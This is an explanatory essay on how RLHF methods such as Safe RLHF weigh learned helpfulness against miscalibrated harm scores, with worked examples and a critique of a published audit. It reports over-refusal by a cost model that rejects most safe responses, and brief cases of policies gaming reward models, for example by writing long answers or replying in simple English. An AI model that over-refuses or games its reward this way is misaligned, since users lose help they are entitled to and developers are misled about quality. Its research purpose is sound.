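# Weighing helpfulness against harm when harm scores are miscalibrated

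## Putting numbers on helpfulness and harm

Developers of AI chatbots want a language model to help its users and avoid doing harm, but these aims sometimes conflict. Several training methods handle the conflict by scoring how well each response serves the user (the helpfulness score, or reward) and how harmful it is (the harm score, or cost). Training then trades one against the other, for example by subtracting harm from helpfulness or by setting a limit on harm. Both scores come from trained models, which make mistakes. A harm score can separate safe responses from unsafe ones quite well and still be a poor guide to how bad the harm is. For example, it might rate instructions for a bomb as barely worse than a cruel joke. The damage from such an error depends on how the training method combines the two scores.

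### From comparisons to scores

Both scores grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to turn a model that continues text into one that answers as people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the process into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people wrote. They then show people different responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a single number that matches those choices as closely as possible. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. In this stage the language model is called the "policy", meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response.

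People cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text, but they can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Raters therefore compare responses instead of scoring them, and the scores come from fitting a model to their choices. In the standard model, Bradley–Terry, the first response's score minus the second's equals the log-odds that people pick the first over the second.

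OpenAI built its InstructGPT models this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contract labelers, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt (nine responses yield 36 pairwise comparisons). The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The fit depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't affect it, and OpenAI had to choose a zero by convention. It shifted the scores so that the answers written by its labelers averaged 0.

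The reward model is an approximation, and a policy trained on its score alone may exploit its errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. If the reward model overrates long answers, training produces long answers. Developers therefore hold the policy near its starting point with a KL penalty. Training maximises

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take each response that the policy writes, divide the probability the policy gives it by the probability the starting model gave it, take the logarithm, and average. The result is zero while the two models are identical and grows as they drift apart. The constant β sets how much extra score a given amount of drift has to earn.

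Liu and colleagues give a closed form for the best policy under this objective, in which a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β). Suppose the starting model writes only two responses, equally often, and one scores 2 points higher. The trained policy writes the higher-scoring one 88% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.5. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change these percentages, because only the gap between the scores affects the policy. The size of that gap matters as much as its direction. The penalty limits how far a wrong score can move the policy, but it doesn't correct the score.

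InstructGPT used a single score, so people had to settle any conflict between helpfulness and harm before the score was computed. OpenAI prioritised helpfulness in training, even for potentially harmful requests, but asked labelers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a complete, well-organised answer ranks highest for helpfulness, while a refusal ranks highest for harmlessness. Each set of rankings was used to train a separate scoring model, and additional safe-or-unsafe labels set the zero of the harm score at the border between safe and unsafe. Conflicts between helpfulness and harm are then settled by a calculation on the two scores rather than by the labelers.

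### What the arithmetic presupposes

Whether arithmetic on a set of numbers is meaningful depends on their scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, only order is meaningful. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but any other increasing numbers would work as well. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 20 to 30. On a ratio scale, such as length or mass, zero means none of the quantity, so "twice as much" is meaningful too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, these temperatures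 are about 333 and 303, so the first is only about 10% higher.

A developer might pick the response with the larger value of helpfulness minus harm. If one response has helpfulness 3 and harm 1, and another has helpfulness 5 and harm 2, the second wins by 3 to 2. But if the harm scores convey only order, they could just as well be 1 and 4, and then the first wins by 2 to 1. Tripling the harm scores, which only changes their unit, also makes the first response win, unless the developer cuts the weight on harm to a third. Adding 10 to both harm scores doesn't change which response wins. Subtraction therefore requires both scores to be on at least an interval scale, with a set exchange rate between their units. A rule that mentions zero, such as "average harm must stay below 0", also requires the zero to be in the right place.

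Averages raise the same difficulty, and RLHF maximises an average. Stevens held that means computed on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, though he conceded that psychologists who used such means anyway often got fruitful results. The error matters more in training a language model, because optimisation pushes the model towards whatever scores well.

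Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, turned the worry into a theorem. In their illustration, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt while model B improves spelling or style on two others. B wins two comparisons out of three. Yet if the medical correction is worth 100 and each cosmetic one 0.2, A is much the better model. They prove that no algorithm that uses only better-or-worse comparisons can pick the most preferred model in every case, since the same comparisons are compatible with different stakes. (The word "every" matters. Comparisons may well suffice where the stakes are similar across prompts.)

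To remedy this, they asked people how much they would pay for each improvement and collected over 25,000 such judgments. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage is unsurprising because the test used the same kind of answer as the training. The payments were also hypothetical. Still, if the amounts had been pure noise, training on them should not have helped.

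### Severity, probability and confidence

Even a perfectly calibrated harm score has to measure something specific, such as the severity of the harm, its probability, or a judge's confidence that the response is harmful. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed, and the model lists them. The possible harm is severe, because someone could use the list to gas a room and kill people. The probability of harm is tiny, because nearly everyone who asks wants to avoid an accident. A judge who has to mark the response as harmful or harmless might be about 50% confident that it is harmful, because the case is on the edge of the rules. The response's harm score could reasonably be "high", "one in a million" or "50%", depending on which quantity it measures.

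*Safety settings*, Google's guide for programmers who use its Gemini models, says their safety filter blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not the severity of the harm. The guide's example is that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader may find the second more severe. Another Google product reports both probability and severity. In a sample output in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, one response gets a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43 for dangerous content, and 0.11 and 0.28 for hate speech.

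Google Cloud defines "probability" as the likelihood that a response is associated with a category of harm, and calls the number attached to it a confidence score. That score is closer to confidence that a label is correct than to the chance that anybody gets hurt, which is much harder to estimate. OpenAI's labelers at first marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the output.

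If one had real probabilities and real severities, one could multiply them to get expected harm. A harm of severity 1,000 with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring has an expected harm of 0.1, while an insult of severity 1 that hurts nine times in ten has an expected harm of 0.9. Zero on the severity scale must mean no harm at all, or the comparison will depend on where zero is set.

Moral philosophers want degrees of wrongness for much the same purpose, because people often have to act while unsure which moral theory is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* observes that it seems better to do something with a 51% probability of being slightly wrong than something with a 49% probability of being an atrocity. Comparing the probabilities alone would favour the second option. Reaching the sensible answer requires knowing how strongly each theory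 favours or condemns an option (its "choiceworthiness"), on a scale where the size of the differences is meaningful. If a slight wrong counts as 1 and an atrocity as 1,000, the expected wrongness is 0.51 for the first option and 490 for the second. If an atrocity counts as only 1.02, the second option has the lower expected wrongness. Many moral theories do not supply such numbers. Kantian ethics, for example, sorts acts by whether they violate the moral law, and gives no basis for claiming that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

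### Four ways a harm score can miss severity

Severity miscalibration is a mismatch between harm scores and true severity, and it comes in four kinds. Suppose three responses have true severities of 0, 1 and 10, and any harm score above zero counts as unsafe.

| What is wrong | Learned harm scores | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero point | −3, −2, 7 | The mildly harmful response passes as safe |
| Unit | 0, 10, 100 | At an unchanged weight, harm costs ten times as much helpfulness |
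| Compression | 0, 1, 1.5 | Severe harm costs little more than mild harm |
| Order | 0, 10, 1 | Mild harm costs more than severe harm |

Adding 3 to every score in the table corrects the zero point, and dividing by 10 corrects the unit. Both errors are easy to make. Comparisons determine Bradley–Terry scores only up to an added constant (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*), so the zero point has to be set some other way. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that reward models differ strikingly in the scale and range of their scores. A weight tuned for one model therefore may not suit another.

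Compression is harder to notice and harder to repair, since no shift or change of unit turns scores of 0, 1 and 1.5 back into 0, 1 and 10. Reward models are commonly tested on how often they rank a pair of responses as people do. OpenAI's reward models reached about 70% with labelers whose choices they had not trained on. A compressed score can get 100% on this test because compression doesn't change which response in a pair scores higher. There is also reason to expect compression in scores learned from people's choices. Nearly everyone would choose a corrected response over one with an obvious spelling error, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, the two improvements come out equally large.

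### The three-response example

The case below and its numbers are invented. A user makes a risky request, and the model can refuse, give a partial answer or answer in full.

| Response | Helpfulness score | True severity | Learned harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Partial answer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Full answer | 5 | 50 | 2 |

This harm score passes the usual checks. It ranks the three responses correctly, and it puts the refusal on the safe side of zero and both answers on the unsafe side. But the spacing is wrong, because the partial answer is 2% of the way from the refusal to the full answer in true severity (1 out of 50) and 75% of the way in learned score (3 out of 4). Shifting the zero or changing the unit wouldn't affect these percentages, so the discrepancy is due entirely to compression. This comparison is possible only in an invented example, since the true severities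 are unknown in real cases.

Moving from the partial answer to the full one adds 3 points of helpfulness and 49 units of true severity. The learned harm score rises by only 1 point, although it rises by 3 for the nearly harmless step from refusing to answering in part.

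## What the Safe RLHF harm score measures

The learned harm scores in the three-response example are invented, but there are reasons to expect Safe RLHF to produce similar ones, with a wide gap between safe and unsafe responses and a narrow gap between bad responses and much worse ones. Safe RLHF calls the network that outputs the harm score the "cost model". Dai and colleagues built it from LLaMA-7B, a small language model from Meta, by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They trained the network on judgments from 70 crowdworkers, who decided whether responses were safe and which ones were worse, but were not asked how bad the harm was.

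### What the crowdworkers judged

Crowdworkers first checked each prompt and response together against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and terrorism. They labeled a response "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. They then saw several responses to the same prompt, with the safety labels attached, and ranked them separately for harmlessness and helpfulness.

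The detailed instructions appear in a companion dataset by much the same team, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Some categories are broad. Under the guide, an answer saying that most Trump supporters have little education gets the same "unsafe" label as one that helps someone bomb a school.

The ranking instructions also leave out severity. They define the safest answer as the one that best removes the risk in the question without adding new risks. Between two answers of similar safety, crowdworkers should favour objective evidence, a neutral stance and less legal risk. A bare refusal counts as safe, but a refusal with advice or legal grounds counts as safer. Two answers that would hurt nobody can therefore get different ranks because one gives better guidance.

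The rules also require every safe response to rank above every unsafe one, whether the unsafe one contains a swear word or a bomb recipe. A model fitted to such rankings will leave a large gap between the scores of safe and unsafe responses, even where the difference in harm is small. In the three-response example, this gap is the 3-point step from the refusal to the nearly harmless partial answer.

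### The loss and the borderline response

Training adjusts the cost model to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the judgments. For each pair of responses, the loss is

−log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse × C_worse) − log σ(s_better × C_better)

where C is the harm score, "worse" marks the response that crowdworkers ranked as more harmful, and s is +1 for an unsafe label and −1 for a safe one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds into a probability. The first term is the Bradley–Terry comparison, which is small when the worse response scores well above the better one. The other two terms are small when unsafe responses score above zero and safe ones below.

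If an unsafe response scores 2 and a safe one scores −2, the three terms are about 0.02, 0.13 and 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the terms are about 4.0, 2.1 and 2.1.

Comparisons alone can't set a zero point, so Dai and colleagues imagine a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and give it a score of zero. Labelling a response unsafe then amounts to ranking it as more harmful than this borderline response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that ranking for a response with harm score C is σ(C − 0) = σ(C). The model therefore predicts that 90% of crowdworkers would label a response with a score of 2.2 unsafe, and that 10% would do so for a score of −2.2.

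The same score now has to predict both how many crowdworkers would label a response unsafe and how many would rank it as more harmful than another response. If 90% would label one response unsafe and 99% another, their scores should be 2.2 and 4.6. The gap of 2.4 then implies that 92% would rank the second response as more harmful, but the actual share may be different. For example, if 99% would label each of two responses unsafe, both scores should be 4.6, which predicts an even split over which is worse. But 99% might agree that one of them is worse, and then no pair of scores would fit all three percentages.

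### A unit of agreement

Suppose 90% of crowdworkers judge response B more harmful than response A, and 90% judge response C more harmful than B. Both gaps in harm score equal the log-odds, ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. The gaps would be the same even if B were twice as harmful as A and C were a thousand times as harmful as B. A gap grows only if more people agree (99% agreement gives 4.6).

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that some set of scores for the responses to one prompt reproduces the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Here the gap from A to C must be 4.4, so 98.8% of people should call C worse than A. If only 90% do, no scores fit all three comparisons, and training can only approximate them. Xing also proves that when exact scores exist, the choices determine them up to an added constant, provided a chain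 of comparisons connects all the responses. But these scores describe people's choices, and inferring harm from those choices takes a further step.

Xing's own model shows one way the step can fail. The log-odds in the model equal a default tendency plus the true difference multiplied by the attention people give it. Suppose a long medical answer contains a dangerous dose that most readers miss. If the true difference is 4, attention is 0.1 and there is no default tendency, the log-odds are 0.4, and only 60% of people pick the dangerous answer as worse. A trivial difference of 0.4 that everyone sees clearly gives the same 60%. Xing found cycles in people's votes between chatbots that sampling noise can't explain, but those votes concerned general quality, so we can't use them to estimate how large the problem is for judgments of harm.

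The cost model also has to estimate log-odds from very little data about each pair of responses. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*, a single choice shows which response someone picked but not how strongly they preferred it, so standard training learns the size of a gap only by generalising from other comparisons. In the smaller version of the BeaverTails data, which has about 30,000 prompt–response pairs, only one crowdworker judged each pair. Ji and colleagues also collected ratings of how confident the crowdworkers were, but the loss doesn't use them.

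In the second and third rounds of training, Dai and colleagues added a penalty of 0.01 times the square of the score, partly to stabilise training. This compresses the scores further. If only the safety label and this penalty affected the score, a response that everybody labels unsafe would score about 3.4, whether it was a slur or a plan for a massacre.

Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure that would detect compression if the true severities were known. It is the correlation between the true and learned distances between items, ignoring the direction of each difference. A value of 1 is ideal, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about distance. In the three-response example, the true distances are 1, 49 and 50, and the corresponding learned distances are 3, 1 and 4. Their correlation is −0.17, even though the harm score ranks every pair of responses correctly.

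### What the labels fix between prompts

Crowdworkers compare only responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the score of every response to another wouldn't change any comparison term. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the worst answer to a question about swearing is more harmful than the mildest answer to a question about explosives.

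The safety labels only partly restrict this freedom. In the three-response example, shifting all three scores by any amount between −1 and +2 keeps the refusal below zero and both answers above it. Within that range, the label terms are smallest at a shift of about +0.7, because there are two unsafe responses and one safe one. If the data contained a second refusal with the same score, the best shift would be about +0.3. The same two answers would then get lower harm scores only because the mix of responses in the data had changed.

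For a prompt with only safe responses, the labels supply an upper limit and no lower one. Where the scores end up then depends on the penalty for large scores, the length of training and what the network has learned from other prompts. (The network uses the same weights for every prompt, so labels on one prompt do influence the scores on others.)

The most important differences in severity are between responses to different prompts, since few prompts get both a slur and a bomb recipe. The only direct evidence linking scores across prompts is the safety label, which records whether a response is unsafe but not how unsafe it is. If 99% of crowdworkers would label each of these responses unsafe, both should get a harm score of 4.6.

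### How well the cost model fits

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of data collection and training, and tested the cost model in each.

| Round | Ranking accuracy | Safety classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |

Classification accuracy fell after round 1, when researchers began red-teaming the language model by writing prompts designed to make it misbehave. Such prompts probably produce more borderline responses.

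A ranking accuracy of about 75% is better than it sounds, because crowdworkers often disagree with one another too. Dai and colleagues report an agreement rate of 66.5% on safety. This figure probably refers to the rankings, because it is closer to the 60.9% agreement in BeaverTails on which response was more harmless than to the 81.7% agreement on the safe-or-unsafe label.

If so, we can estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach. Suppose each crowdworker independently gives the more popular answer with probability p. Two crowdworkers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 66.5% when p is about 79%. A model could therefore expect to match one crowdworker's rankings at most about 79% of the time, and less if some pairs are harder than others. On this estimate, the cost model is already close to the limit. More training on the same kind of judgment would not improve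 its accuracy much, and would not help it measure severity.

The rankings are still useful for training. Ji and colleagues trained the chat model Alpaca-7B with the ranked harm score and, separately, with scores from 14 classifiers, one per category of harm. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses with those of the original Alpaca. The model trained on the ranked score won 82.6% of the harmlessness comparisons. Training on the highest of the 14 classifier probabilities gave 64.5%, and training on their average gave 59.1%. Averaging may do badly because a response that falls into several categories isn't necessarily worse than one that falls into only one.

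### The Certifiable Safe RLHF audit

A much harsher verdict on the cost model comes from Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a paper they revised in 2026. They argue that it reacts to alarming words rather than to meaning, and that the ranking term pushes safe responses over the border. Their alternative is a classifier that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. They fine-tuned it from a Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 labelled examples, with no rankings. (They also replaced the multiplier in Safe RLHF's training with a fixed penalty.)

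To compare the two judges, they took 1,000 prompts from their own test data and collected responses from a model trained with Safe RLHF and from their own model. Experts checked the responses that each judge labeled safe.

| Responses from | Judge | Passed as safe | Experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF cost model | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | New classifier | 786 | 714 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF cost model | 230 | 217 |
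| Certifiable Safe RLHF | New classifier | 898 | 842 |

The cost model and the classifier were each right 91% of the time when they passed a Safe RLHF response. They differed in what they rejected. The experts judged at least 714 of the 1,000 Safe RLHF responses safe, and the cost model passed 86 of those, at most 12% of the safe responses.

Some individual scores look odd too. A novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response says this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. On a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), the cost model gave this response 0.80 and the classifier gave it 0.05. The cost model also gave 0.59 to a list of ways to kill time at an airport.

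Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming and 200 harmful ones. The score is 0.7 times the share of correct verdicts on the harmless prompts plus 0.3 times the share on the harmful ones. On Safe RLHF responses, the cost model scored 0.07 and the classifier scored 0.91. On responses from their own model, the cost model scored 0.32 and the classifier scored 0.96.

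These numbers are less independent of the first test than they look. On the harmful prompts, the cost model got credit for only 14 of 200 Safe RLHF responses. A judge that calls nearly everything unsafe would have scored very well if the correct verdict were "unsafe", so judges seem to have earned credit for recognising refusals as safe. Under that rule, a judge that passed every response would score a perfect 1. The human reviewers scored 0.89 and 0.92, below the classifier both times. XSTest therefore confirms that the cost model rejects many responses, but it can't show that the classifier rejects the right ones.

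### Whether comparisons drown out labels

Pandit and colleagues support their charge against the ranking term with a small calculation. Take two responses that both have a safe label. One has a harm score fixed at −0.9, and crowdworkers rank the other as slightly more harmful. The label pushes the second response's score C down and the comparisons push it up. For k responses there are k(k−1)/2 possible comparisons but only k labels, so the score settles where

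k × σ(C) = k(k−1)/2 × σ(−0.9 − C)

With five responses, there are ten comparisons but only five labels. C is then about 0.1, which puts a response labeled safe on the unsafe side. As the number of responses, k, grows, comparisons outnumber labels by more.

The Safe RLHF loss instead counts a response's label once for every pair the response appears in. Each pair contributes one comparison term and two label terms, so five responses give ten comparison terms and twenty label terms. Each response appears in four pairs, so its label counts four times. The calculation above also lets all ten comparisons raise a single response's score, although the response takes part in only four of them. With one label term for each comparison, the condition becomes σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), so C is −0.45 and the response stays on the safe side, however many others there are.

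The BeaverTails version of the loss averages the label terms instead of adding them, which halves their weight. With the labels weighted too lightly, the response would indeed end up at about 0.1, whether there were two responses or fifty.

A second calculation in the same paper swaps the two responses in Safe RLHF's loss, putting the safer one where the more harmful one belongs. This makes the loss appear large for a pair that the cost model scored in the right order. With the responses in the correct positions, the comparison term is only 0.03.

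A weaker version of the objection is correct. Comparing two safe responses pushes the score of one towards zero, even if both are harmless. That distorts the size of the scores, but it doesn't explain why the cost model rejected 906 of 1,000 responses.

### Why the audit's figures are so low

A misplaced cut-off could explain it. The cost model's raw scores lie on both sides of zero, but the audit reports them on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper doesn't state how they were converted. If the conversion used σ, a raw score of zero became 0.5, so a cut-off at 0.5 was in the right place. But if the raw scores ran from −20 to 10 and were rescaled linearly, zero would become 0.67, and a cut-off at 0.5 would reject every response with a raw score above −5.

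Another test in the paper also suggests this kind of error. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, the cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but it also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 57.8%, whereas Dai and colleagues measured between 85% and 96%. A cut-off that is too low produces this pattern. If the cut-off was too low, the error is in the zero point, and adding a constant to the scores would correct much of it.

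Other tests favour the cost model. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), which introduced a training method called RePO, used a released Safe RLHF cost model both for the harm scores during training and to evaluate the trained model's responses. Such training teaches the language model to write responses that this particular cost model scores low. The test prompts also came from the Safe RLHF data. The researchers avoided using the cost model on prompts from another source because they thought it might be inaccurate there.

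Testing on familiar prompts, with a language model trained on the same judge's scores, would raise the pass rate. The audit's prompts would lower it because they include many jailbreaks (wordings designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse). But the audit found the same excess of rejections on Safe RLHF's own test data, so unfamiliar prompts can't be the whole explanation. The cut-off is still the most likely cause of the rest.

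Some of the audit's evidence doesn't depend on the cut-off. The cost model gave 0.985 to a plain refusal to name a good place for a murder, and 0.839 to a list of ways for characters in a dystopian novel to smuggle information past surveillance. The reviewers labelled the list unsafe, but no cut-off can reject it and pass the refusal. Words such as "harming" in the response may have raised the refusal's score. The free offset between prompts could also explain the high score, since a question about murder may raise the scores of all the responses to it. Separating these explanations would require keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the wording of the response.

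Pandit and colleagues also define "unsafe" differently from Safe RLHF. They built the classifier and chose the definition behind its labels, so the comparison favours the classifier. They label a response unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, regardless of what the user intends. Safe RLHF's categories also cover foul language, prejudice and one-sided political opinions. A rude answer that wouldn't help anyone do harm could be unsafe under Safe RLHF's rules but safe under theirs, and the cost model would then be marked wrong for judging it as it was trained to.

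The best evidence for the classifier comes from an outside benchmark. Pandit and colleagues used Safe RLHF's training method to train one language model with the cost model and another with the classifier, then tested both on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench. Human reviewers judged 57% of responses safe with the cost model and 71% with the classifier. WildGuard, a safety classifier from a different group, classified 53% and 68% as safe. If the cost model's only flaw were a cut-off that is too strict, it would probably make a language model more cautious, so the result suggests that it also ranks some responses to jailbreaks in the wrong order.

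### A classifier without severity

Training on labels alone stops rankings from affecting the scores of safe responses, but it also removes the only information about which of two unsafe responses is worse. The classifier's score is the probability of an unsafe label, so a response that everyone would label unsafe should score close to 1 however much harm it could do.

In the paper's own examples, the classifier gave 0.99 to the tips for smuggling information in a dystopian novel and 0.89 to a response about using social media to track and abduct a child. Both scores are far above the cut-off, so the classifier labels both responses correctly, but anyone who read the scores as severity would conclude that the tips for the novel were worse. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that a binary label can't capture degrees of harm and suggest severity scales as future work.

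## Subtracting harm from helpfulness at a fixed weight

The simplest way to train on both scores is to multiply the harm score by a constant and subtract the result from the helpfulness score:

combined score = helpfulness − ν × harm

The weight ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how many points of helpfulness offset one point of harm. With ν = 2, a response that scores one point higher on harm must score more than 2 points higher on helpfulness to get a higher combined score. Developers choose ν before training and use the same value for every prompt.

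*TherapyGym* (2026), which trains chatbots to act as therapists, uses a reward of this kind. An AI judge reads a ten-turn conversation and rates the chatbot on nine therapy skills, each worth up to 1 point. Training then subtracts 0.1 for each of four categories of safety problem that the judge finds. The judge rates each skill from 0 to 6 before rescaling, so each penalty equals a 0.6-point drop in one skill's original rating. The penalty is the same for all four categories, regardless of how severe the problem is.

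### Which errors a weight can repair

A wrong unit is easy to correct. If every harm score is ten times too large, for example, the developer divides ν by ten. A wrong zero point shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, so it doesn't change how they rank under this method. The same is true of the arbitrary offsets between prompts in Safe RLHF's harm score.

Compressing the harm scores can change how the responses rank. The table gives the combined scores of the refusal, the partial answer and the full answer in the three-response example, in that order.

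| ν | Using true severity | Winner | Using learned harm scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0, 1.95, 2.5 | Full answer | 0.1, 1.95, 4.9 | Full answer |
| 0.5 | 0, 1.5, −20 | Partial answer | 1, 1.5, 4 | Full answer |
| 1.5 | 0, 0.5, −70 | Partial answer | 3, 0.5, 2 | Refusal |
| 3 | 0, −1, −145 | Refusal | 6, −1, −1 | Refusal |

With true severity, the partial answer ranks first at any weight ν between 0.061 and 2. With the learned harm scores, it never ranks first, because the full answer does below ν = 1.25 and the refusal does above it. A developer who raises ν to make the model more careful would see it switch directly from full answers to refusals.

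The KL penalty makes the switch gradual, because it leaves some probability on every response. Suppose the starting model writes all three responses equally often and β = 1. At the most favourable weight, the trained model gives the partial answer 86% of the time if it learns from true severity, and 9% of the time if it learns from the compressed scores.

The same weight ν also applies to every prompt. Suppose that on a prompt about swearing, the worst response is 1 unit more severe than a refusal and its harm score is 3 points higher. On the dangerous prompt in the three-response example, the full answer is 50 units more severe than the refusal and its harm score is 4 points higher. To penalize each unit of true severity equally, ν would have to be 37.5 times as large on the dangerous prompt as on the one about swearing.

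### When a middle option can win

No weight selects the partial answer, as a comparison with a random mix of full answers and refusals shows. A policy that answers in full 40% of the time and otherwise refuses has an average helpfulness of 2, the same as the partial answer. Its average learned harm score is −0.4, compared with 1 for the partial answer, so its combined score is higher at every positive weight. That combined score is an average of the scores for a full answer and a refusal, so at least one of them must also beat the partial answer. By true severity, however, the partial answer is far better, with a severity of 1 compared with the policy's average of 20.

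The general rule follows from two inequalities. Take three options that rise in both helpfulness and harm. Let H be the helpfulness gap between the lowest and the highest, and D the harm gap. The middle option lies a fraction h of the way up in helpfulness and a fraction c of the way up in harm. It beats the lowest option if

ν < hH / (cD)

and the highest option if

ν > (1 − h)H / ((1 − c)D)

Some weight meets both conditions exactly when c, the middle option's share of the harm range, is smaller than h, its share of the helpfulness range. The partial answer has 40% of the helpfulness range. Its share of the harm range is 2% by true severity but 75% by learned score, so some weight lets it win under true severity, but no weight does under the learned score.

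If the refusal and the partial answer kept their learned harm scores of −2 and 1, the full answer would need a harm score above 5.5 for any weight to favour the partial answer over the other two. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 99% of crowdworkers would have to rank the full answer as more harmful than the partial one.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, give a case where the middle does win. A response is a number y between 0 and 1, and the two rewards are 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². Moving from 0 to the midpoint gives up 25% of the first reward and gains 75% of the second, so equal weights pick the midpoint. They found the same pattern in a real language model. When one reward favoured responses of length 50 and another favoured length 150, both with penalties that grew with the square of the miss, training on the average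 produced medium-length responses. (They regard this as a defect, because no user had asked for medium length.)

The rule shares a known limit of weighted sums. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes a choice of weights as a flat surface that slides towards the set of possible outcomes until it touches. The surface can touch places where the set bulges outward, but it can't reach into a dent, so no choice of weights selects the outcomes there.

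Other formulas can select a response in the dent. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which improves the software around AI agents, scores each candidate by its worst weighted shortfall from a target. In the three-response example, let the target be the best helpfulness score (5) and the best learned harm score (−2). With equal weights, the worst shortfalls are 5 for the refusal, 3 for the partial answer and 4 for the full answer, so the partial answer wins. But it would also win if its true severity were 49, because the calculation uses only the learned scores.

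### Seven fixed weights in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues compared fixed weights with their own method, which adjusts the weight during training. They trained Alpaca-7B on helpfulness minus ν times harm, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses with the original model's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Weights of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but those models improved less than the Safe RLHF model. The tested weights span a factor of 10,000, and the acceptable ones lie between 0.5 and 5. A developer who doesn't know the units of the two scores could easily miss that range.

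We can't tell from the experiment how much of the trouble came from miscalibrated harm scores, because every run used the same kind of learned harm score and the comparison was between ways of setting the weight. Compression would produce a narrow range of good weights, but the range could also be narrow with perfect scores. Isolating the effect of miscalibration would require two runs with the same training method, one using learned harm scores and the other using severity ratings. GPT-4's verdicts wouldn't be enough to judge the result, because they show which response is less harmful but not by how much.

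The runs may also have differed in how far the models could drift. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues divide the combined score by 1 plus the weight, which keeps a large weight from overwhelming the KL penalty. Their recipe for ordinary RLHF does not. If the fixed-weight runs followed the ordinary recipe, the KL penalty at ν = 100 was about fifty times weaker, relative to the scores, than in Safe RLHF at the same weight. That could have caused some of the damage at the highest weights.

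### Letting the spread of the scores set the weight

Recent work on training with several rewards has focused on the problem of combining rewards that have different units. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them together before this step.

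*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) proves that when rewards are added together, the one with the larger spread has more influence. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are about 0.20 and 0.98. In one experiment, a small Llama model was trained to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability varied more, and the model learned to reply in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. In a similar experiment with Chinese, the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%.

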